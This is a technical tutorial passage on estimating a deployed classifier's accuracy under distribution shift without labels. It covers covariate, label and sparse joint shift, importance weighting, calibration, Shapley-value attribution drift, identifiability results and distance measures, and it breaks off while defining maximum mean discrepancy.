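# Estimating model performance under distribution shift and monitoring changes in feature attribution

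## Deployed models, missing labels and the kinds of distribution shift

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case (a card payment, a loan application, an X-ray image) and returns a prediction about it. Its developers fit it to past cases with known correct answers, called labels, and measure its accuracy on other labelled past cases that they kept out of the fitting. This measurement is a good forecast of accuracy on new cases only while those cases come from the same population as the old ones. New cases often differ because customers change, prices rise or a hospital buys a new scanner. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the labelled data developers used to train and validate a model (the source data) and the data it receives after deployment (the target data).

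Performance estimation means estimating a model's accuracy on the target data before the labels arrive, or when they never will. A related practice tracks how much each input feature contributes to the model's predictions, which also requires no labels.

### Why labels come late or never

A bank often learns that a card payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it. According to the payment processor Adyen's documentation page *Dispute timeframes*, cardholders generally have up to 120 days from the transaction to do so, and up to 540 days for some Visa and Mastercard payments, such as pre-orders and travel. A payment that nobody has disputed after a month may still turn out to be fraudulent.

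Churn, the loss of customers, has a delay built into its definition. Zindi's *Expresso Churn Prediction Challenge* (2021), a contest for an African telecoms company, counted customers as lost once they had made no transactions for 90 days, so it takes three months to fully check a forecast made today. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that loan defaults also take months to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait a "blind period" and adds that regulated institutions also need time to validate and install new software, and that six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

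Some labels never arrive. A lender finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses this case to show that the labels a lender does collect form a biased sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that accuracy may look steady among the labelled cases while it falls for people whose outcomes nobody records. Acting on a prediction can also change the label. If a company offers a discount to a customer who is predicted to leave, and the customer stays, the company cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the discount worked. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists such corrective action, along with delay, among the reasons monitoring teams lack labels.

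### Data, model behaviour and performance

Without labels, engineers monitor substitute measures, and they can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. Three questions need to be kept separate.

Inputs alone can show whether the data have changed, up to sampling error. A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution, and a distribution distance measures how much they differ. Banks commonly use the Population Stability Index, which compares the share of cases in each of several bins, and treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov notes that such thresholds lack theoretical grounding.

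A deployed model is usually the same fixed function from one month to the next, but the features that drive its predictions can change with the cases it receives. Feature attributions quantify this change. For example, a credit model's predictions may have depended mostly on income last year and depend mostly on existing debt this year, because the applicants now differ more in debt.

The model's owner wants to know whether performance has fallen, and this is the only one of these questions that involves labels. A large change in the inputs can leave accuracy unchanged if it affects features the model hardly uses, or if it brings in more of the cases the model handles well. As Leest and colleagues stress, detecting a shift therefore does not show how it affects the model.

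### Notation and three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the input features of a case and $y$ for its label. The source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label in the source data, and $p_t(x,y)$ does the same for the target data. Someone monitoring a deployed model has labelled samples from $p_s(x,y)$ but only unlabelled samples from $p_t(x)$, the distribution of target inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's numerical output, for example a probability of default, and $\hat y(x)$ the label it predicts. Target accuracy is the probability that the prediction is right:

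$$\mathrm{acc}_t = P_{(x,y)\sim p_t}\bigl(\hat y(x) = y\bigr).$$

Any joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same. The definitions of covariate and label shift below follow *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022).

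Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $p_s(y\mid x) = p_t(y\mid x)$. Mougan Navarro gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers record coughs in quiet hospital rooms, but users cough into their phones with the television on. The inputs differ, but this is pure covariate shift only if a given recording indicates the disease with the same probability in both settings. That condition will probably fail if far fewer phone users than hospital patients are infected.

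Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, $p_s(y) \neq p_t(y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, $p_s(x\mid y) = p_t(x\mid y)$. For example, more patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but it produces the same symptoms. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. When 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, the probability that a feverish patient has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), about 47%. When 30% have flu, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), about 77%. So label shift generally changes $p(y\mid x)$ too. It is treated as a separate kind of shift because $p(x\mid y)$ is stable, so only the label proportions need to be estimated.

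Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so that the same input now has different answers. Mougan Navarro's example is the price of a city-centre flat, which could drop sharply during the pandemic although the flat had not changed. A model that had learned the old prices would overvalue it.

Concept shift can be invisible in unlabelled data. If $p(x)$ stays the same and only $p(y\mid x)$ changes, every statistic computed from inputs and predictions keeps its old distribution. Solozobov injected artificial shifts into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. His combined label-free monitor detected covariate and mixed shifts in every monitoring window, but it missed concept shift whenever the inputs were unchanged, as any label-free monitor would have.

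### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, labelled source data are enough to estimate target accuracy. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the model's prediction for input $x$ is right. Because the model is fixed and $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed, $a(x)$ is the same in source and target, and only the frequency of each $x$ differs. Importance weighting corrects for this difference by weighting each labelled source case by how common its input is in the target data relative to the source data.

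$$\mathrm{acc}_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\,a(x) = \sum_x p_s(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\bigl[\,w(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat y(x)=y\}\,\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.

If a model is right for 90% of long-standing customers and 70% of new ones, and the source data contains 80% long-standing and 20% new customers, its accuracy there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%. After deployment, the company's rapid growth changes the shares to 40% and 60%. Each long-standing customer in the source data now gets the weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each new one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated accuracy on the target data is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.7 = 78%, calculated without any target labels.

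A distribution distance cannot replace an estimate of performance, because it does not take into account how accurate the model is for each group. The Population Stability Index for this change in customer shares is about 0.72, far above the customary alarm level of 0.2. It would still be 0.72 if the model were right for 80% of both groups, although accuracy would not change. If the model were right for 90% of new customers and 70% of long-standing ones, the index would again be the same, but accuracy would rise from 74% to 82%.

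Importance weighting requires every kind of case in the target data to occur in the source data, because reweighting cannot add a missing group. Groups that are rare in the source data also cause practical problems. With 1,000 labelled source customers, the 200 new ones carry 60% of the total weight in the example. The weighted sample is then worth about 500 unweighted cases, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. If new customers made up 1% of the source data, each would have a weight of 60, and ten people would carry 60% of the total weight. With many features, there are no obvious groups to count, so the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ must also be estimated, which introduces further error.

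Under label shift, the weights are $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ instead. The target proportions $p_t(y)$ are unknown, but we can recover them because $p(x\mid y)$ is stable. In the flu example, suppose the clinic sees a fever in 31% of its winter patients. If $q$ is the share with flu, then $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.31$, so $q = 0.3$. This gives the clinic the flu rate without laboratory tests, but the result depends on the assumption that $p(x\mid y)$ is stable. Garg and colleagues proved that without some assumption about the shift, target accuracy is not identifiable, meaning that the available data do not determine it uniquely.

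### Calibration

Many models attach a probability, or confidence, to each prediction. A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time, so about 900 of 1,000 predictions made with confidence 0.9 should be correct. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Several estimation methods therefore start from the average confidence, which can be computed without labels.

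A model that is calibrated on source data may not stay calibrated after a shift. For example, the customer model could give every prediction a confidence of 0.86. It would be calibrated on the source data, where 86% of its predictions are right, but not on the target data, where 78% are right. A model that gave 0.9 to long-standing customers and 0.7 to new ones would stay calibrated through the same change. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, a model calibrated on the source stays calibrated on the target exactly when, among inputs that receive the same confidence, the average true probability of each label is the same in source and target.

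They also measured the expected calibration error of image classifiers. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. When they calibrated a model on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then tested it on sketches of the same kinds of object, the error rose from 1.47 to 55.8. Moving from two collections of digit images to a third raised it from 1.54 to 16.2. The change from photographs to sketches is harsher than most deployed models undergo, so the first increase doesn't predict how much a credit model's error would rise.

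Under label shift, even an ideal model becomes miscalibrated. The clinic's 47% estimate of flu for a feverish patient was exactly right when 10% of patients had flu, but it is far too low in winter, when more patients have it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) makes the general point that the best possible classifier for the source data is calibrated on that data but still needs correcting for the target data.

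### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much an input feature contributed to one prediction. The most common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players. Here the players are the features, and the profit is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

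The calculation starts with every feature unknown and reveals the features one at a time. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(T)$ the expected output when only the features in the subset $T$ are known. Revealing feature $j$ changes the expected output by $v(T\cup\{j\}) - v(T)$. That change can depend on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

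$$\phi_j = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{j\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $d!$ orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $j$. Each order starts at the average output, $v(\varnothing) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and ends at the actual prediction, $v(N) = f(x)$. The steps in between must add up to the difference, and so must their averages:

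$$\sum_{j\in N}\phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Two further properties matter for monitoring. Features that are interchangeable in the game get equal values, and a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, together with additivity (the attributions of a sum of two games are the sums of the separate attributions), these properties uniquely determine the Shapley value. But they do so for a given $v$, and to define $v$ for a model, someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown.

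Interventional Shapley values draw the absent features from the data independently of the known ones, so that $v(T) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{N\setminus T})]$. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values draw them conditionally on the known ones, so that $v(T) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_T = x_T]$. The interventional version can feed the model impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work history, and its attributions then reflect outputs that no real case produces. The conditional version avoids this, but it can attribute part of a prediction to a feature that the model ignores, because that feature is correlated with one that the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses this choice.

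Specialists disagree about which version is the better default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. For monitoring, source and target attributions should at least use the same version.

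Suppose a linear model is $f = 0.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, its features average 0.4 and 0.5, and the case to explain is $x = (1, 0)$. The average output is 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.67, and the output for this case is 0.80. In the interventional version, revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.67 to 0.85, and revealing $x_2$ then lowers it to 0.80. In the opposite order, the expected output falls from 0.67 to 0.62 and then rises to 0.80. In both orders, $x_1$ adds 0.18 and $x_2$ subtracts 0.05. Each attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, which gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 and 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05. They sum to 0.13, the difference between this case's output and the average output.

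In the conditional version, this shortcut is guaranteed to work only if the features are independent. Suppose that both features take only the values 0 and 1, and that $x_2 = 1$ in 75% of the cases where $x_1 = 1$. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ then raises the expected value of $x_2$, and learning that $x_2 = 0$ lowers the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.2. The same formula now gives about 0.22 and −0.09, which again sum to 0.13. The model and the case are the same as before, and only the correlation has changed. Conditional attributions can therefore drift when the correlation between features changes, even if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

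Commercial monitoring services track attribution drift, a change in the distribution or average size of attributions between source and target data. In the linear example, suppose that the mean of each feature rises by 0.3. The average interventional attribution then goes from 0 to 0.09 for $x_1$ and from 0 to 0.03 for $x_2$, measured against the source means. A test on the raw inputs would treat the two changes much the same, whereas the attributions scale each change by the model's reliance on the feature. The reference point has to stay fixed, because both averages would be zero again if they were recomputed against the new means. The calculation does not use the label $y$, so a pure concept shift leaves every attribution unchanged.

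## Two populations with the same unlabelled data and different accuracies

A factory uses a model to predict which of its machines have a worn bearing. The only input comes from a vibration sensor, with $x=1$ if the machine vibrates beyond a set limit and $x=0$ otherwise. The label is $y=1$ for a worn bearing and $y=0$ for a sound one, and engineers can learn it only by taking the machine apart. In the source data, half the machines have worn bearings. The sensor gives $x=1$ for 90% of the machines with worn bearings and 30% of those with sound ones. The model predicts "worn" whenever $x=1$, so its source accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%.

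A year later 84% of the machines vibrate, up from 60%, and nobody has taken any of them apart.

One explanation is that heavier loads make more machines vibrate, but a vibrating machine is as likely to have worn bearings as before. This is covariate shift. In the source data, 75% of vibrating machines had worn bearings (0.45/0.60), and 87.5% of still machines had sound ones (0.35/0.40). If both rates still hold, the accuracy is now 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

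Another explanation is that the machines have aged, so more bearings are worn, but worn and sound bearings each cause vibration as often as before. This is label shift. The share $q$ of worn bearings must satisfy $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.84$, so $q = 0.9$, and the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

| Share of machines | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
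| Vibrating, worn | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| Vibrating, sound | 15% | 21% | 3% |
| Still, worn | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Still, sound | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| Model accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

In both target columns, 84% of the machines vibrate, so the sensor data are the same. The factory cannot even tell from these data whether the model has got better or worse.

Let $a$ be the share of vibrating machines that have worn bearings and $b$ the share of still machines that have sound ones. The accuracy is $0.84a + 0.16b$. Without any restriction on the shift, the sensor data put no limit on $a$ or $b$, so the accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%. An accuracy of zero would mean that every vibrating machine is sound and every still one worn. An engineer would rule that out from knowledge of machines, not from the sensor data. Weaker knowledge of this sort also narrows the range. For example, if neither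 rate can have changed by more than 5 percentage points, the accuracy is between 72% and 82%.

### The proposition and its proof

Garg and colleagues proved that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if $p_s(x,y)$, $p_t(x)$ and the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine $p_t(y\mid x)$.

The "if" part holds because, when only one $p_t(y\mid x)$ is possible, multiplying it by $p_t(x)$ gives the whole target distribution, which is enough to compute the accuracy of any classifier.

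For the "only if" part, suppose that there are two labels and that two candidates remain. Write $\eta(x)$ and $\eta'(x)$ for the probability of $y=1$ given $x$ under each. They differ on some set of inputs that actually occurs in the target data. For a classifier that predicts $\hat y(x)$, the difference between its accuracies under the two candidates is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\eta} - \mathrm{acc}_{\eta'} = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\bigl[\eta(x)-\eta'(x)\bigr]\,\bigl(2\hat y(x)-1\bigr).$$

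The last factor is $+1$ where the classifier predicts 1 and $-1$ where it predicts 0. For a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $\eta$ is larger and 1 wherever $\eta'$ is larger, every term in which the candidates differ is negative, so the classifier is strictly less accurate under $\eta$ than under $\eta'$. Since both candidates fit all the data and assumptions, its accuracy is not identifiable.

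In the factory, the probability of wear is higher under label shift than under covariate shift for both vibrating machines (96% against 75%) and still ones (56% against 12.5%). The classifier from the proof therefore predicts "sound" for every machine. It would be right for 35% of them under covariate shift and 10% under label shift, a gap of 25 points. For the factory's own model, the two terms have opposite signs, +18 points for vibrating machines and −7 for still ones, so the gap is 11 points, between 77% and 88%.

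An estimation method computes a number from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and the same data always give the same number. If two populations produce the same data but the model's accuracy differs between them, the estimate must be wrong for at least one. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method works for every kind of shift, including the one they propose in the same paper, Average Thresholded Confidence. If the factory knew that it faced either covariate or label shift, but not which, the safest single estimate would be 82.5%, which would be wrong by 5.5 points in either case.

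Their own illustration uses continuous inputs. Source inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, one for each label, in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Target inputs come from the same curves in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. This same target input distribution could result from label shift, where the label proportions change but each label keeps its curve, or from covariate shift, where the input distribution changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same.

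Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because one term in their appendix has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the error under covariate shift minus the error under label shift is

$$(\alpha-\beta)\left[\int_{\hat y=1} r(x)\,dx - \int_{\hat y=0} r(x)\,dx\right],\qquad r(x)=\frac{\phi_1(x)\,\phi_2(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

The function $r$ is large where the curves overlap. If $\alpha = 1/2$ and the classifier's threshold is midway between the curves, the two integrals are equal and so are the error rates. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ, such as one that always predicts 1.

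### What the proposition leaves open

The midpoint classifier shows why it matters that the proposition covers all classifiers at once. The accuracy of one particular model can be identifiable even when $p_t(y\mid x)$ is not, because the differences between the candidates may cancel for that model. A monitoring team would have to know that this holds for its own model, and it cannot learn that from the sensor readings alone.

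The proposition also does not rule out methods that estimate accuracy well on common shifts. Such a method relies on an assumption, perhaps unstated, and good results on benchmark datasets are evidence that the assumption roughly holds for shifts like the ones in those datasets.

Finally, the result concerns identification rather than sample size, because the proof already assumes exact knowledge of $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$. With readings from 1,000 target machines, the standard error of the share that vibrate is about 1.2 points, which adds roughly 0.1 points of uncertainty to the covariate-shift estimate and 0.4 to the label-shift estimate. A million more readings would shrink both uncertainties but leave the 11-point gap unchanged. A few labels would help far more. If engineers took apart 20 of the still machines, they would expect to find about 17 or 18 sound bearings under covariate shift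 and about 9 under label shift.

### Learning a predictor and scoring one

Older results concern a related task, domain adaptation, in which a learning algorithm must use labelled source data and unlabelled target data to produce a good classifier for the target. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might guarantee success: covariate shift, a small distance between the source and target inputs, and the existence of a single classifier in the learner's allowed class that has low error on both source and target.

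Covariate shift and a small distance between source and target are not enough to guarantee low error on the target. In one construction, source inputs lie on the odd multiples of a small number $\xi$ and all have label 0, while target inputs lie on the even multiples. The distance compares how much probability the two distributions put on each interval, and by this measure source and target are almost identical. There are two possible targets, one with every label 1 and one with every label 0. Both satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both source and target. The learner gets the same data either way, and whatever classifier it outputs, its errors on the two targets add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on at least one of them. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and the existence of a classifier that does well on both source and target are not enough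 either.

The trick uses inputs that are missing from the source, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving those inputs a tiny source probability would change nothing important. $p_t(y\mid x)$ would then be identifiable in principle, but a source sample of ordinary size would contain none of the points that matter, so identifiability alone does not guarantee that learning succeeds. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target cases, so unlabelled data do help under suitable assumptions.

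The 2010 paper also gives two examples of reweighting the source data to resemble the target before learning. Both have the same unlabelled data, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target inputs all in a short stretch at the top end. In the first example, the labels in that stretch are the same in the source and the target. Learning from the reweighted data then brings the target error close to 0, while learning from the original data gives an error close to 1. In the second, the target labels are the opposite of the source labels, and the reweighted data gives an error close to 1 while the original data gives one close to 0.

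A small distance and a good common classifier are sufficient assumptions. For any classifier in the class, the source and target errors differ by at most the distance plus the smallest total error, which is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the class can achieve. This bound also applies to scoring an existing model, but it can be very loose. In the factory, if the class contains all four possible rules for a single yes-or-no input, the bound under covariate shift is 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91, which allows a change of 91 points when the actual change is 3. The distance can be estimated from unlabelled data, but the smallest total error depends on the missing target labels.

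Some later methods transform the inputs until source and target look alike, then train a classifier on the result. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, where the transformed source and target look alike and the classifier has low error on the source but still fails on the target.

Learning a good target predictor and scoring a given one require different knowledge. Suppose the engineers know only that most vibrating machines have worn bearings and most still ones have sound bearings. Then the factory's model is the best possible rule, but its accuracy could be anywhere above 50%. Suppose instead the supplier reports that 65% of all bearings are worn. Then the rule "always predict worn" is exactly 65% accurate, but nobody knows whether a better rule exists. The two tasks become equivalent only when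 someone wants the accuracy of every classifier, because that would reveal $p_t(y\mid x)$ and with it the best predictor. Garg and colleagues call the two problems equally hard in this sense.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, the target accuracy is identifiable for inputs that occur in the source, because the source data determine $p_s(y\mid x)$ and the target shares it. It is not identifiable for other inputs. If 5% of the factory's machines are a new type absent from the source data, the accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall accuracy is uncertain by 5 percentage points, however well importance weighting works on the rest.

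For label shift, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover the new label proportions from the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each label for each true label. They call the method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). Epidemiologists had used the same idea since the 1960s. A fixed model's prediction depends only on $x$, so if $p(x\mid y)$ is stable, then so is the probability of each prediction given the true label. Let $C_{ij}=p_s(\hat y=i,\,y=j)$ be the confusion matrix, $\mu_i = p_t(\hat y = i)$ the share of target cases for which the model predicts $i$, and $w_j = p_t(y=j)/p_s(y=j)$ the unknown weight for label $j$. Then

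$$\mu = C\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

For the factory, with "worn" first,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.84\\0.16\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.15\\0.05&0.35\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_1=1.8,\quad w_0=0.2.$$

Half the source bearings were worn, so the new share of worn bearings is 1.8 × 0.5 = 90%. Reweighting the correct predictions gives an accuracy of 1.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 88%.

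Besides label shift, the method requires that every label in the target occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. The model may be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, as long as it tells the labels apart to some extent. The better it does so, the less data the method needs. In the factory, the two vibration rates differ by 0.6, so a 1-point error in the observed share of vibrating machines becomes a 1.7-point error in the estimated share of worn bearings. If the rates were 0.35 and 0.30, the same 1-point error would become 20 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind on the squared error of the weights. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible.

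Causal knowledge helps in choosing between the two assumptions. Lipton and colleagues repeat an observation by Schölkopf and others that covariate shift suits models that predict an effect from its causes, and label shift suits models that predict a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. In the factory example, neither assumption is safe, because a worn bearing makes a machine vibrate and vibration also wears bearings out. Lipton and colleagues also point out that neither assumption is true when something unobserved affects both inputs and labels.

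### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed a weaker assumption. Suppose a company predicts which customers will leave, and the share who leave has risen in some states and fallen in others. The label proportions and the relation between state and label have both changed, so neither label shift nor covariate shift need hold. But the other features may still have the same distribution as before among customers with the same state and label.

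In general, let $I$ be a set of at most $m$ of the $d$ features, and let $I^c$ be the rest. Source and target differ by a sparse joint shift if

$$p_s(x_{I^c}\mid x_I, y) = p_t(x_{I^c}\mid x_I, y).$$

The labels and the features in $I$ may change together in any way. This is label shift when $m=0$ and allows every shift when $m=d$, so nothing is identifiable in that case.

For fixed values of the features in $I$, the problem is a label-shift problem again, and the remaining features have to tell the labels apart. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, makes this connection explicit: his identifiability theorem amounts to the confusion-matrix method applied separately at each value of the shifted features. Once the label rates at each value are known, ordinary source probabilities can be corrected for the target:

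$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{p_t(y\mid x_I)}{p_s(y\mid x_I)}\,p_s(y\mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_{y'}\dfrac{p_t(y'\mid x_I)}{p_s(y'\mid x_I)}\,p_s(y'\mid x)}.$$

We don't know in advance which features are in $I$, and two different sets might each explain the target inputs but imply different accuracies. Chen and colleagues therefore require that, for every rival set $J$ of at most $m$ features, the features outside both $I$ and $J$ have linearly independent distributions across the labels. Roughly, no label's distribution may be a weighted combination of the others'. If $m$ is more than half of $d$, $I$ and $J$ can together include every feature, and the condition fails. For two labels, Tasche's version requires the features outside both sets to carry some information about the label that those inside do not already provide. The factory model has only one feature, so if that feature is in $I$,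 no other feature is left to identify the shift.

Chen and colleagues' estimation procedure, SEES, looks for a weight $w(x,y)$ that depends on the label and at most $m$ features and makes the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs. Each source case scores 1 if the model's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the estimated change in performance is the average of $(w-1)$ times this score over the source cases. The features that the weight depends on serve as an explanation of the shift.

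SEES has two versions, SEES-d for discrete features and SEES-c for continuous features. For each candidate set of $m$ features, SEES-d fits the weights by linear regression so that the reweighted source data reproduce how often the model's predictions occur together with small groups of feature values in the target data. It then keeps the set that fits best. SEES-c builds the weight from functions the user chooses, with a penalty intended to keep the number of features small. It also needs $p_s(y\mid x)$. Chen and colleagues use the model's own probabilities in its place, so errors in those probabilities carry over into the weights. Tasche reports inconsistencies in the algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

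In a simulation with COVID-19 test data, Chen and colleagues set the positive rate to 40% for both young and old people in the source, and to 50% for the young and 80% for the old in the target. An old person with a positive test should get a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a young one 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. BBSE has to give both the same weight. KLIEP, a standard method for covariate shift, sets the weights without using the label. The true change in accuracy was 15.5 percentage points. SEES-d estimated 16.7, BBSE 26.3 and KLIEP 1.58. The simulation satisfies sparse joint shift by design, so it shows that SEES-d can work when that assumption is true.

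Real shifts are a harder test. Chen and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model (a combination of many small decision trees) on data from one state or year and estimated how much its accuracy would change on another. The table gives the root mean square error of those estimates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Shift between | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
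| Employment | States | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper's reported error reduction of up to 66% comes from comparing SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance data. On the same data, SEES-c's error is 19% lower than BBSE's, and SEES-d does slightly worse than BBSE. SEES-c has a clearer advantage over BBSE between states, with 44% lower error for employment and 37% for income. In simulations, the error of SEES often grew as more features shifted along with the label, and both versions were slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift.

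### Which assumptions unlabelled data can refute

Unlabelled data can never refute the claim that $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same, because any distribution of target inputs can be combined with the old $p_s(y\mid x)$ to give a valid joint distribution. The accompanying claim about overlap can be refuted with unlabelled data, for instance when a new type of machine appears.

Unlabelled data can refute label shift more easily. Label shift implies that between 30% and 90% of the factory's machines vibrate, whatever the share of worn bearings. If a large sample showed 95%, the equation would give a share of worn bearings of 108%, which is impossible, so label shift would be false. Extra features make the test stricter. Suppose a second sensor finds that 80% of worn bearings and 20% of sound ones are hot. With 90% of bearings worn, label shift predicts that 74% of all bearings are hot, so an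 observed share of 50% would refute it. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar, general test, which reweights the source data by the estimated label weights and checks whether the inputs then match those of the target.

They present it as a test of whether label shift is a good approximation. The test can show that label shift is wrong, but passing it is weak evidence that label shift is right. A 74% share of hot bearings, like any other share, would be compatible with covariate shift, and the model's accuracy might still be 77%.

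Sparse joint shift with a small $m$ can fail in the same way, when no weight that depends on so few features makes the inputs match. But Tasche shows that if the assumption holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set that contains it. Allowing more features never worsens the best possible match, and at $m=d$ the match is always perfect, so a good match does not show that $m$ is large enough.

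Tasche also showed that when the mix of states changes but the distribution of inputs within each state does not, the relationship between inputs and labels may still have changed. His counterexample keeps those inputs the same and replaces each probability $p_s(y=1\mid x)$ with its square, so that a customer who had a 50% chance of leaving now has a 25% chance. Covariate shift is then false, and so is sparse joint shift if the other features carry information about the label that the state does not. Under that same condition, the two assumptions are either both true or both false whenever the inputs within each state keep their distribution. Someone who already has reason to believe one of them can then use covariate shift, which Tasche prefers in this situation because it is easier to handle.

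## Image classifiers and the attempt to predict accuracy from the distance between datasets

A monitoring team that cannot justify any assumption about the shift can still measure the distance between the source and target inputs. If accuracy reliably fell as this distance grew, the team could use the distance to estimate accuracy. Much of the evidence on this comes from image recognition, where researchers can blur or rotate labelled pictures to produce hundreds of shifted datasets, then compare each estimate with the true accuracy.

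### What each distance compares

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value $z$, take the share of source cases at or below $z$ and the share of target cases at or below $z$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$Z=\sup_z\,\bigl|F_s(z)-F_t(z)\bigr|.$$

The KS statistic runs from 0 to 1. The KS test converts it to a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. Testing 100 unchanged features at the 5% level should produce about five false alarms, so analysts often use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests.

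The Population Stability Index (PSI) also takes one feature at a time. If bin $i$ holds a share $s_i$ of the source cases and $t_i$ of the target cases, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (t_i-s_i)\,\ln\frac{t_i}{s_i}.$$

The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and it is infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two datasets.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. It needs a kernel $\kappa(x,x')$, a function that scores how similar two cases are. Let $x,x'$ be two random source cases and $u,u'$ two random target cases. Then

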